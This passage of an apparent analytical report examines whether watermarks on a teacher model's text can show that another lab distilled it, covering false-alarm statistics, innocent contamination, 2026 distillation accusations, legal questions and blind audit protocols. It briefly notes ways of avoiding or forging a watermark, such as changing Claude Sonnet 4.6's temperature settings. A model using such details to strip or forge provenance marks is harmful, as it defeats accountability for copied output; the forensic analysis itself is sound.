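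A test that counts green tokens needs the same independence, which is easy to lose. Sander and colleagues got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a clean student, even though they had counted each combination of window and next token only once. Independence still failed because the marked teacher had written the prompts. If a prompt asks a clean model to repeat a sentence, the model returns the sentence with its green tokens.

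Reading mode has a similar problem. If a marked passage contains "The weather is nice. The weather is", almost any model will predict "nice" next, and the auditor will count a green token that the model took from the passage. Sander and colleagues therefore skip any window that already appeared in the prompt or earlier in the passage. Skipping these windows corrected the text-only result and, with open access, raised the clean student's average p-value from 0.053 to 0.46. A clean model should average about 0.5, because its p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

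Repetition also causes false alarms. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a clean model produces 100 different combinations, of which 58 are green. The p-value is about 0.07. If the model produces the same text ten times and the auditor counts every token, 580 of 1,000 are green and the p-value falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, although the repeats add no evidence about the key.

A fixed key can also cause false alarms if it happens to favour common phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* explains that this could raise the green rate of unmarked text from 50 to 50.5 per cent, giving a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 tokens, 0.0008 with 100,000 and 10⁻²³ with a million. Discarding repeats helps but, according to the paper, may not be enough. The researchers tried 50 keys on 100 short unmarked texts, kept the one whose p-values were spread most evenly, and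 then checked its false-alarm rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. The second check matters because the short texts contained only about 20,000 tokens per key, too few to reliably reveal a shift of half a percentage point.

The same paper shows that the usual test fails badly with WaterMax, which selects whole passages that score well. On about 100,000 marked tokens from rephrased Dickens, a model that had not been trained on the marked text got a p-value of 10⁻⁶, while the same model got 0.93 with an ordinary green-list mark.

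An auditor can look for such faults by running the whole test on a clean model with many random keys. About 5 per cent of the keys should give a p-value below 0.05, and about 1 per cent below 0.01. Huang and colleagues did this with 1,000 keys on two unmarked models, and the false-alarm rate generally stayed at or below the threshold. For STAMP, which compares published and private versions of a document, they found false-alarm rates as high as 15.8 per cent at a threshold of 5 per cent. STAMP assumes that the two versions are, on average, equally easy for a clean model to predict. That is true over all possible keys, but an owner uses only a handful, and one of them may make the published versions slightly easier to predict throughout.

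The check has to repeat every step that involves the key. If the prompts carry the real key's mark and the auditor scores the answers with 1,000 other keys, the scores for those keys will look normal and the auditor will miss the copying fault. In their text-only check, Sander and colleagues had the teacher write new prompts for each key they tried.

### Contact without copying

Even a valid test can't show how the mark reached the model. One route is the public web, where people post chatbot answers in articles, forums and product reviews. A developer who collects web pages will collect some of these answers without using the teacher.

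Another is a purchased dataset. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for writing that a developer has paid them to do. The developer may believe it has bought human text.

The mark can also arrive through an intermediate model. A small company might download an open model and fine-tune it, unaware that the model's makers had distilled it from the teacher. The company's model would then test positive for a teacher the company had never used.

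A shared base model causes similar confusion. If the teacher and the suspect were both built on it, they may share habits and synonym preferences that neither learned from the other. Drawing a random key after the base model is finished avoids most of this problem. But if the owner used the same key in an earlier product and the base model was trained on that product's text, every model built on the base may start with a trace of the mark.

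Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, describe a less direct way for a mark to reach a model. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". If a developer removed every extract of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the name appears in reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. A model can therefore learn a mark from what other people write about a published text, without being trained on the text itself.

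This matters most for planted facts. A food blogger who repeats the invented recipe for Heritage Pie spreads the mark even in new wording. A green-list mark depends on exact token sequences, so it spreads mainly when people copy the text itself. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend planting random strings where only an automated collector is likely to read them, so that nobody quotes them. A chatbot's owner can't easily do this, because people ask for its answers in order to use them.

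Someone could also forge an owner's mark by learning to imitate it, then spread text that carries it. An innocent developer's model trained on that text could test positive.

### A rising background

A mark's background level is the amount of it that models absorb in these ways. This level should rise as owners mark more of their output and people publish more of that output. Marked text also accumulates, so a key in use for five years will probably have a higher background level than one introduced last month.

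More testing makes this problem worse. If public text raises an innocent model's share of green tokens by only 0.1 percentage points, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green, about 3.4 million scored tokens are enough to detect this trivial amount of contact with a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

Once there is a background, the auditor should compare the suspect with similar models whose developers did not distil the teacher. If b is their average green rate and σ is the standard deviation between them, a better score is

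z = (g − b) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N + σ²)

Scoring more tokens shrinks the first term under the root but leaves σ unchanged. Suppose the suspect has an excess of 0.7 points over 225,000 tokens, roughly what Sander and colleagues' results imply for a marked share of 10 per cent. That is 7.7 standard deviations above chance. But if innocent models average an excess of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation σ of 0.2, the suspect's excess is only 1.8 standard deviations above their average, and the p-value is about 0.03.

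### When the teacher itself answers

An auditor with text-only access may be testing a different model from the suspect one. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had diverted customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own. WDEZ reports a further allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek used those answers as training data. An auditor who found a teacher's mark in text from such a service could not tell from the total count whether the company's own model had learned it.

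Testing each answer separately could distinguish a student model from a service that sends some requests to the teacher, much like reading Meselson and Stahl's bands. With a mark as strong as the one Sander and colleagues used, a 300-token answer from the teacher would score about 8 standard deviations above chance, while one from a student with an excess of 1 percentage point would average about 0.4. If the service sent one request in twenty to the teacher, the overall excess would also be about 1 point, but it would come from a few heavily marked answers among unmarked ones. A student's answers would form a single group, slightly above chance.

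### A model that gives another's name

Many suspicions begin when a chatbot introduces itself as a rival's product. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) describes tests by Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 trials without any prompting. The behaviour disappeared from 20 July, which suggests that Moonshot changed something on its servers, though the model's lineage presumably stayed the same. Berczi and Kim write in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* that such reports suggest "distillation and/or training-data contamination". According to RedUSERS, they do not consider any of their results proof that a developer distilled a specific model.

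This kind of confusion is common. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that named another company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are probably the names that appear most often in text about AI. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports a case that reverses the usual accusation, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

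That post also provides the best evidence that a wrong name can come from distillation. It describes fine-tuning open models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, after removing every answer that named a model or a laboratory. The students often began to identify as GPT or Claude. The post's explanation is that a model that writes like Claude comes to identify as Claude. If so, Claude-like text from the public web might have the same effect.

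Four of the 41 models in *Just Ask* named Anthropic. Suppose models not distilled from Claude do this at the same rate, about 10 per cent, and every model distilled from Claude does it. An auditor who put the chance of distillation at 10 per cent should raise it to about 53 per cent after seeing a model name Anthropic. A wrong name is therefore a good reason to run a proper test, but weak evidence of copying.

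### From a positive result to a probability

The same calculation applies to a watermark test. Suppose 10 per cent of suspected developers deliberately distilled the teacher, the test detects 80 per cent of their models, and its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. The probability that a developer with a positive result copied is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 99 per cent

Now suppose that 30 per cent of the innocent developers' models have absorbed enough marked public text to fail the test. The test still detects the mark as accurately as before, but the probability that a developer whose model fails has copied drops to about 23 per cent. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 suspected developers.

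| | No innocent contact | 30% of innocent models have absorbed the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who copied and test positive | 80 | 80 |
| Innocent developers who test positive | About 1 | About 271 |
| Probability that a positive model has absorbed the mark | 99% | 99.8% |
| Probability that its developer copied deliberately | 99% | 23% |

In the right-hand column, the auditor can be almost certain of the second claim even though the third is probably false. A stricter p-value threshold would not help much, because the innocent models do contain the mark. For a positive result to mean a 90 per cent probability of copying, at most about 1 per cent of innocent models could test positive for any reason.

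Screening many models is a separate source of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.01, about ten of 1,000 clean models will fail by chance, as the earlier example showed. To keep the probability of even one false alarm below 1 per cent, the threshold for each model has to be 10⁻⁵.

Trying many keys has the same effect. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that its upper limit on false detections rises with the number of keys. An owner who gives each of 10,000 customers a separate key and tests 1,000 models for all of them runs ten million tests, and would expect about 100 false matches at a threshold of 10⁻⁵. Keeping the chance of any false match to about 1% would require a threshold of 10⁻⁹, which takes only about 6.6 times as much text as a threshold of 0.01. Tests that rank the real key among decoys have more difficulty reaching low thresholds. With 999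 decoys, the real key ranks first by chance once in 1,000 tests, so screening 1,000 models with one key would produce about one false match on average.

### Precautions before the test

The owner should draw the key at random and commit to it before releasing any marked text. To commit, the owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the key, a short code that does not reveal the key but lets anyone check later that the owner has not changed it. Without this commitment, an owner could try 100,000 keys on a clean model and typically find one with a p-value near 10⁻⁵.

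The commitment should also state how many keys exist, because an owner could otherwise register thousands and reveal only the best match. The auditor should fix the prompts, the amount of text, the rule for repeats and the threshold before testing the suspect model. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a separate set of keys to choose the threshold for their word pairs.

Control models provide a further check. A model finished before the mark existed can't have absorbed it, so a test that flags several such models is faulty. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses models not trained on the marked data to work out what scores to expect by chance.

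Old models can't be used to measure the current background because they predate the marked text on the web. Some recent models may be undisclosed students of the teacher, so using them could make the background look too high. Old models are also worse controls for planted habits than for random keys. For example, if older chatbots asked fewer follow-up questions, a newer one could look marked for that reason alone.

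The best protection against innocent contact is to limit where the mark appears. An owner could reserve one key for requests that look like bulk collection, or for a customer whose contract forbids publishing the answers. Little of that text is likely to reach the public web. If this reduced the share of innocent models that had absorbed the mark from 30 to 1 per cent, the probability that a positive result meant copying would rise from 23 to about 89 per cent. The reserved key would also mark less of a student's training data, which could make copying harder to detect. But even if the test's power halved to 40 per cent, the probability would still be about 80 per cent.

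A reserved key would also link the model to evidence about conduct. In its February 2026 accusations, Anthropic cited more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such records can show that someone collected answers and hid their identity, but not what they did with the answers. A key used only for those accounts could show that the answers had reached a particular model. The owner would still have to establish who ran the accounts and whether the model's developer knew where the text came from.

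## Can today's watermarks, evidence and laws support such an audit?

Anthropic and Google now watermark text from their models, so part of what a lineage test needs already exists. Anthropic started watermarking to comply with a European labelling law, and its watermark is better suited to labelling than to testing lineage. The main accusations of distillation in 2026 rely on other evidence, such as account records.

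### What providers mark now

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that machines can recognise it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The code describes ways to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can expect more predictable enforcement.

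Anthropic signed in July. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament scheme that Google published in 2024. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. New models carry the mark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the mark also covers text that customers obtain through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably add it when a customer changes the temperature or two similar settings. Someone collecting that model's answers might therefore avoid the mark by changing those settings.

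*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a live test of Google's SynthID-Text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google then adopted the watermark for Gemini and Gemini Advanced, its consumer chatbots at the time. The paper does not establish whether Google also marks text sold to developers through its API, where a competitor would probably collect it.

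OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the code, according to the European Commission's list of 18 November 2026. It is unclear which method OpenAI uses for text. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI as a SynthID partner but does not say whether the partnership covers text, and SynthID also covers other kinds of content.

None of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused in September appears on the list. Article 50 still applies to any of them that offer a system in the EU. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and file metadata but only encourage watermarks. Copied text does not keep the file's metadata, so the metadata would not help trace a student model.

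### How well SynthID-Text suits a lineage test

Anthropic's key is meant only for estimating how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a given text. A student model's answers are a different case, because Claude did not write them.

The mark is also weakest in some of the material that competitors want most. Anthropic expects less of it in code and exact factual answers. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and targeted coding and software tool use. Those answers can still contain marked explanations and code comments. The problem is worse with a more capable teacher because, as Dathathri and colleagues note, larger and more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty.

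Some distillation produces hardly any text to mark. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the grades for reinforcement learning. A grade such as 7 out of 10 is too short to carry a text watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* designed its marked scores for this situation, but no provider is known to use them.

Long windows also make a watermark harder for a student model to learn. Dathathri and colleagues used a window of four preceding tokens in their experiments. Anthropic has described its window only as "a few words" and has not published its other settings, so results for the published scheme may not apply to Claude.

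*Watermark Basins* is the most direct test of whether SynthID-Text passes to a student when the auditor has access only to text. The researchers trained 50 students for each window length on fully marked mathematics solutions. The table shows the percentage of students they detected.

| Window | Gradient test, 1% false alarms | Gradient test, 0.1% false alarms | Token count, 1% false alarms | Token count, 0.1% false alarms |
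|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100 | 100 | 38 | 8 |
| 2 tokens | 100 | 98 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 tokens | 96 | 78 | 8 | 4 |

These figures are encouraging for the gradient test, but the auditor knew the subject and used the instruction from the students' training. The open-access test of SynthID-Text in *TextSeal* also used a window of three and ran the tournament over 10 rounds, whereas Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. No published experiment seems to have tested whether SynthID-Text transfers with its published window of four.

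Finally, Anthropic promises that nothing in the watermark or its key can reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation, which limits what an auditor can learn. A separate key for suspicious accounts would make innocent contact much less likely, but it would be hard to reconcile with this promise. Anthropic could perhaps assign such a key to a type of traffic instead of a person, but it would have to tell customers that it had more than one key.

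### What the accusations rest on

Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners to attribute the campaigns it described in February to three laboratories. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the requests matched the company's public product plans. In describing the campaigns, Anthropic cited no mark in any resulting model.

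This could be strong evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, although only Anthropic can see the logs. It is weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards. The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic may be able to tell from its logs that a reseller received an answer, but not which customer got it. A mark in a finished model could link the answers to the company that trained on them.

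The US government made a broader accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about it on 23 April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

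The agencies' summary and their findings on DeepSeek and Moonshot describe access routes, periods and the models queried. They cite no watermark and no test of a finished model, and they don't explain how the agencies know which answers went into which model. Moonshot's list of sources includes GPT-oss-20b, but learning from that model requires no false account because OpenAI released its weights for anyone to download and use.

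China's government rejected the advisory. The Ministry of Commerce said the allegations have "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and added that US developers' reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that this did not address the allegations against individual companies, and that none of the six was publicly known to have offered a rebuttal by then.

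A lineage test could help establish the facts in this dispute, but it could not resolve the two governments' disagreement over whether distillation is a normal commercial practice.

### Dates that do not fit

Some of the agencies' claims about DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The agencies allege that the company distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

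| Alleged source | When it came out | Could it have helped train the original V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, two Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | February to July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | No, and they also came out after mid-2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, because these are not exact product names | Unclear |

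The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August. That usage would explain the second row, but the end date must still be wrong if DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared on 29 September 2025. Such mistakes show why an outsider needs something to check besides the agencies' account, though they don't show that the wider accusation is false.

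Dated keys would have provided it. Suppose Anthropic had started using a new key with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. The original R1 could not contain that key, so it would be a clean control. An auditor could then test the May update and V3.1 for the same key. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the auditor could test fixed copies of all three.

Claude's watermark can't support such an audit retrospectively. Anthropic announced it on 14 August 2026, and the campaigns described in the advisory took place between late 2024 and mid-2026. The watermark also came too late for Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives K3's release date as 16 July 2026, four weeks before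 Anthropic's announcement. The absence of the watermark from K3 would therefore not be evidence that Moonshot trained it without Claude's data.

Google may be better placed to run such an audit. The advisory lists Gemini models among the sources for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Google had adopted SynthID-Text by October 2024. If Google also watermarked the answers these companies received, it could already look for its key in their models, though no such test is public.

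For future models, a key first used on a teacher's release day could answer one of China's arguments. In its earlier reply about K3, the Commerce Ministry cited the "extremely short interval" between US and Chinese model releases as a fact the US had ignored. Anthropic reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. If the old and new Claude models had used different keys, a MiniMax model trained on answers from both might have contained both keys. Finding the newer key would have proved that even the latest answers arrived in time to be used in training.

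### What a finding would mean in law

A mark would be most useful in a claim for breach of contract. Anthropic says the three laboratories violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A developer who bought a dataset from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, even if its model contains Anthropic's key. China's Commerce Ministry also calls the broad geographic restrictions in US companies' user agreements unfair, and a defendant might argue the same.

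The Commerce Ministry stresses that Chinese open models are available to US companies, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation. A mark from R1 in an American model would therefore be evidence that the model descends from R1, but not that its developer committed a breach.

Copyright offers the provider less, because US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. A provider would therefore struggle to claim copyright in answers that its model wrote. The watermark does not change this, because the word choices it introduces come from a secret key, not a person. Such a claim would also be awkward for US laboratories, which face many lawsuits for training on other people's work without a licence.

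Trade-secret law depends on how the developer got the information. US federal law allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly but treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so fraudulent accounts could matter more than the distillation itself. The provider would still have to identify a secret, and answers sold to millions of customers are a poor candidate. Hidden reasoning traces are a better one, and Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's. If a provider watermarked its hidden traces with a separate key, finding that watermark in another company's model would suggest that the traces had leaked. A developer who copied a closed model's weights would face a stronger claim, because the weights are secret.

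In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A mark alone might not meet this standard. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of innocent models had absorbed the mark from public text, a positive result meant only a 23 per cent probability of deliberate copying. Suppose the provider also has account records that would be 20 times as likely to exist if the developer had copied deliberately as if it had not. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the odds of deliberate copying rise from about 0.3 to about 6, or a probability of about 86 per cent.

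The US government can act on less evidence. In a July post reproduced by the Japanese news site PC Watch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. US officials can add an organisation without watermark evidence if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against national security or foreign policy interests. A public test might matter more to others, such as European companies deciding whether to keep using a Chinese model. The Next Web noted in September that no European regulator had commented on that question.

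### Who should hold the key and run the test

A provider that tests a competitor has a conflict of interest, but it also has good reason not to share its watermark key, because anyone with the key could remove the mark from collected answers or forge it in other text.

Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code also restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, because the method is less reliable than others. An outside auditor could use such a detector for a rough test. If it flagged 1 per cent of answers from clean models and 1.3 per cent of the suspect's answers to the same prompts, the auditor would need about 20,000 answers to establish that difference with a p-value of 10⁻⁵. But a detector built for single passages doesn't let the auditor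 discard repeated windows or concentrate on those that the student learned, so the test would waste much of the evidence and could raise false alarms.

The gradient test offers a better division of labour. *Watermark Basins* allows either the provider or an authorised third party to run it. The test never uses the key itself, only text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under decoys, so the auditor could run it blind:

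1. The provider has the teacher answer 512 prompts under each of 1,000 keys, one real and 999 decoys, and numbers the resulting batches at random.
2. It publishes a hash of the real batch's number combined with a long random string, so that nobody can guess the number.
3. The auditor collects the suspect's answers to different prompts, scores all 1,000 batches and publishes the ranking.
4. The provider reveals the number and the string.

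This would take 512,000 teacher answers, but the provider could use them to test many suspects. Later tests would no longer be blind.

The provider could still cheat by generating the real batch with a different version of the teacher, whose style resembles the suspect's, so that the batch ranks first because of its style rather than the key. The auditor should therefore supervise how the batches are generated or check that they differ only in the key. The auditor should also buy ordinary answers from the provider beforehand and confirm that the real batch carries the same mark.

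Reading mode does need the key, because someone has to look up whether each predicted token is favoured. The auditor could instead blind the provider by sending it unlabelled sets of predictions from the suspect and several clean models. The provider would score each set and learn only afterwards which was the suspect's.

The access that the auditor needs depends on how the developer distributes the model.

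| Suspect | What the auditor can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Download a fixed copy, run reading mode and compare the weights with those of possible ancestors | Running a very large model |
| Closed, text-only | Collect answers through ordinary accounts, then run the gradient test and the token count | The company can change the model or pass requests to another one |
| Closed, with the developer's cooperation | Test a sealed copy and inspect the training data | Making sure the data are complete |

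The first case can be demanding. PC Watch gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes even at 8 bits each. For a closed model, the auditor should save every answer with its date, because the company may alter the model once the accusation becomes public. It also helps if the company cannot recognise the auditor's accounts.

When a model may have been trained on any of several teachers, a shared testing body would be more practical than a separate audit for each teacher. The European code already allows for something similar. The law firm Freshfields lists a detector run by a group of signatories among the ways to let people check content without trying every provider's detector. Such a body could check a suspect model for every member's key if it corrected for the number of tests, but nobody appears to have given one that job.

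### What training records could add

A cooperative developer can give an auditor its training data, which is much more informative than answers from the finished model. The auditor can then look for the mark in the text itself, before training has diluted it, and needs far less text than when testing the model.

This would also provide a direct estimate of the marked share. If the detector flags a fraction f of all documents, a fraction a of unmarked ones and a fraction d of marked ones, the marked share is

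s = (f − a) / (d − a)

Suppose the detector flags 1 per cent of unmarked documents and 90 per cent of marked ones. If it flags 5.5 per cent of the training set, about 5 per cent of the documents carry the mark. This estimate requires no reference models. The detector would still miss reworded answers, but the training set might include the originals or a record of the rewording.

The developer could hand over a cleaned-up dataset, so the auditor needs evidence that this dataset produced the model. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a protocol for this, often called proof of training data. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and commits to them, the data and the code. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each one, and checks that the result is close to the next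 saved copy. The auditor has to allow a small margin because chips may add numbers in a different order each time.

Random checks are good at catching large omissions. If the developer falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, repeating 50 of them would catch at least one false one about 40 per cent of the time, and repeating 300 would do so about 95 per cent of the time. For a leading model, repeating even a few intervals could be expensive. The records also have to begin with random weights or a model whose history the auditor knows. Otherwise, the developer could train on the teacher's answers first and present the result as the starting point.

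Developers have little reason to keep such records unless a customer, regulator or court might ask for them. The records would be an innocent developer's best defence against a false match. If its model tested positive because it had been trained on public chatbot text, the records could show which web pages the marked text came from.
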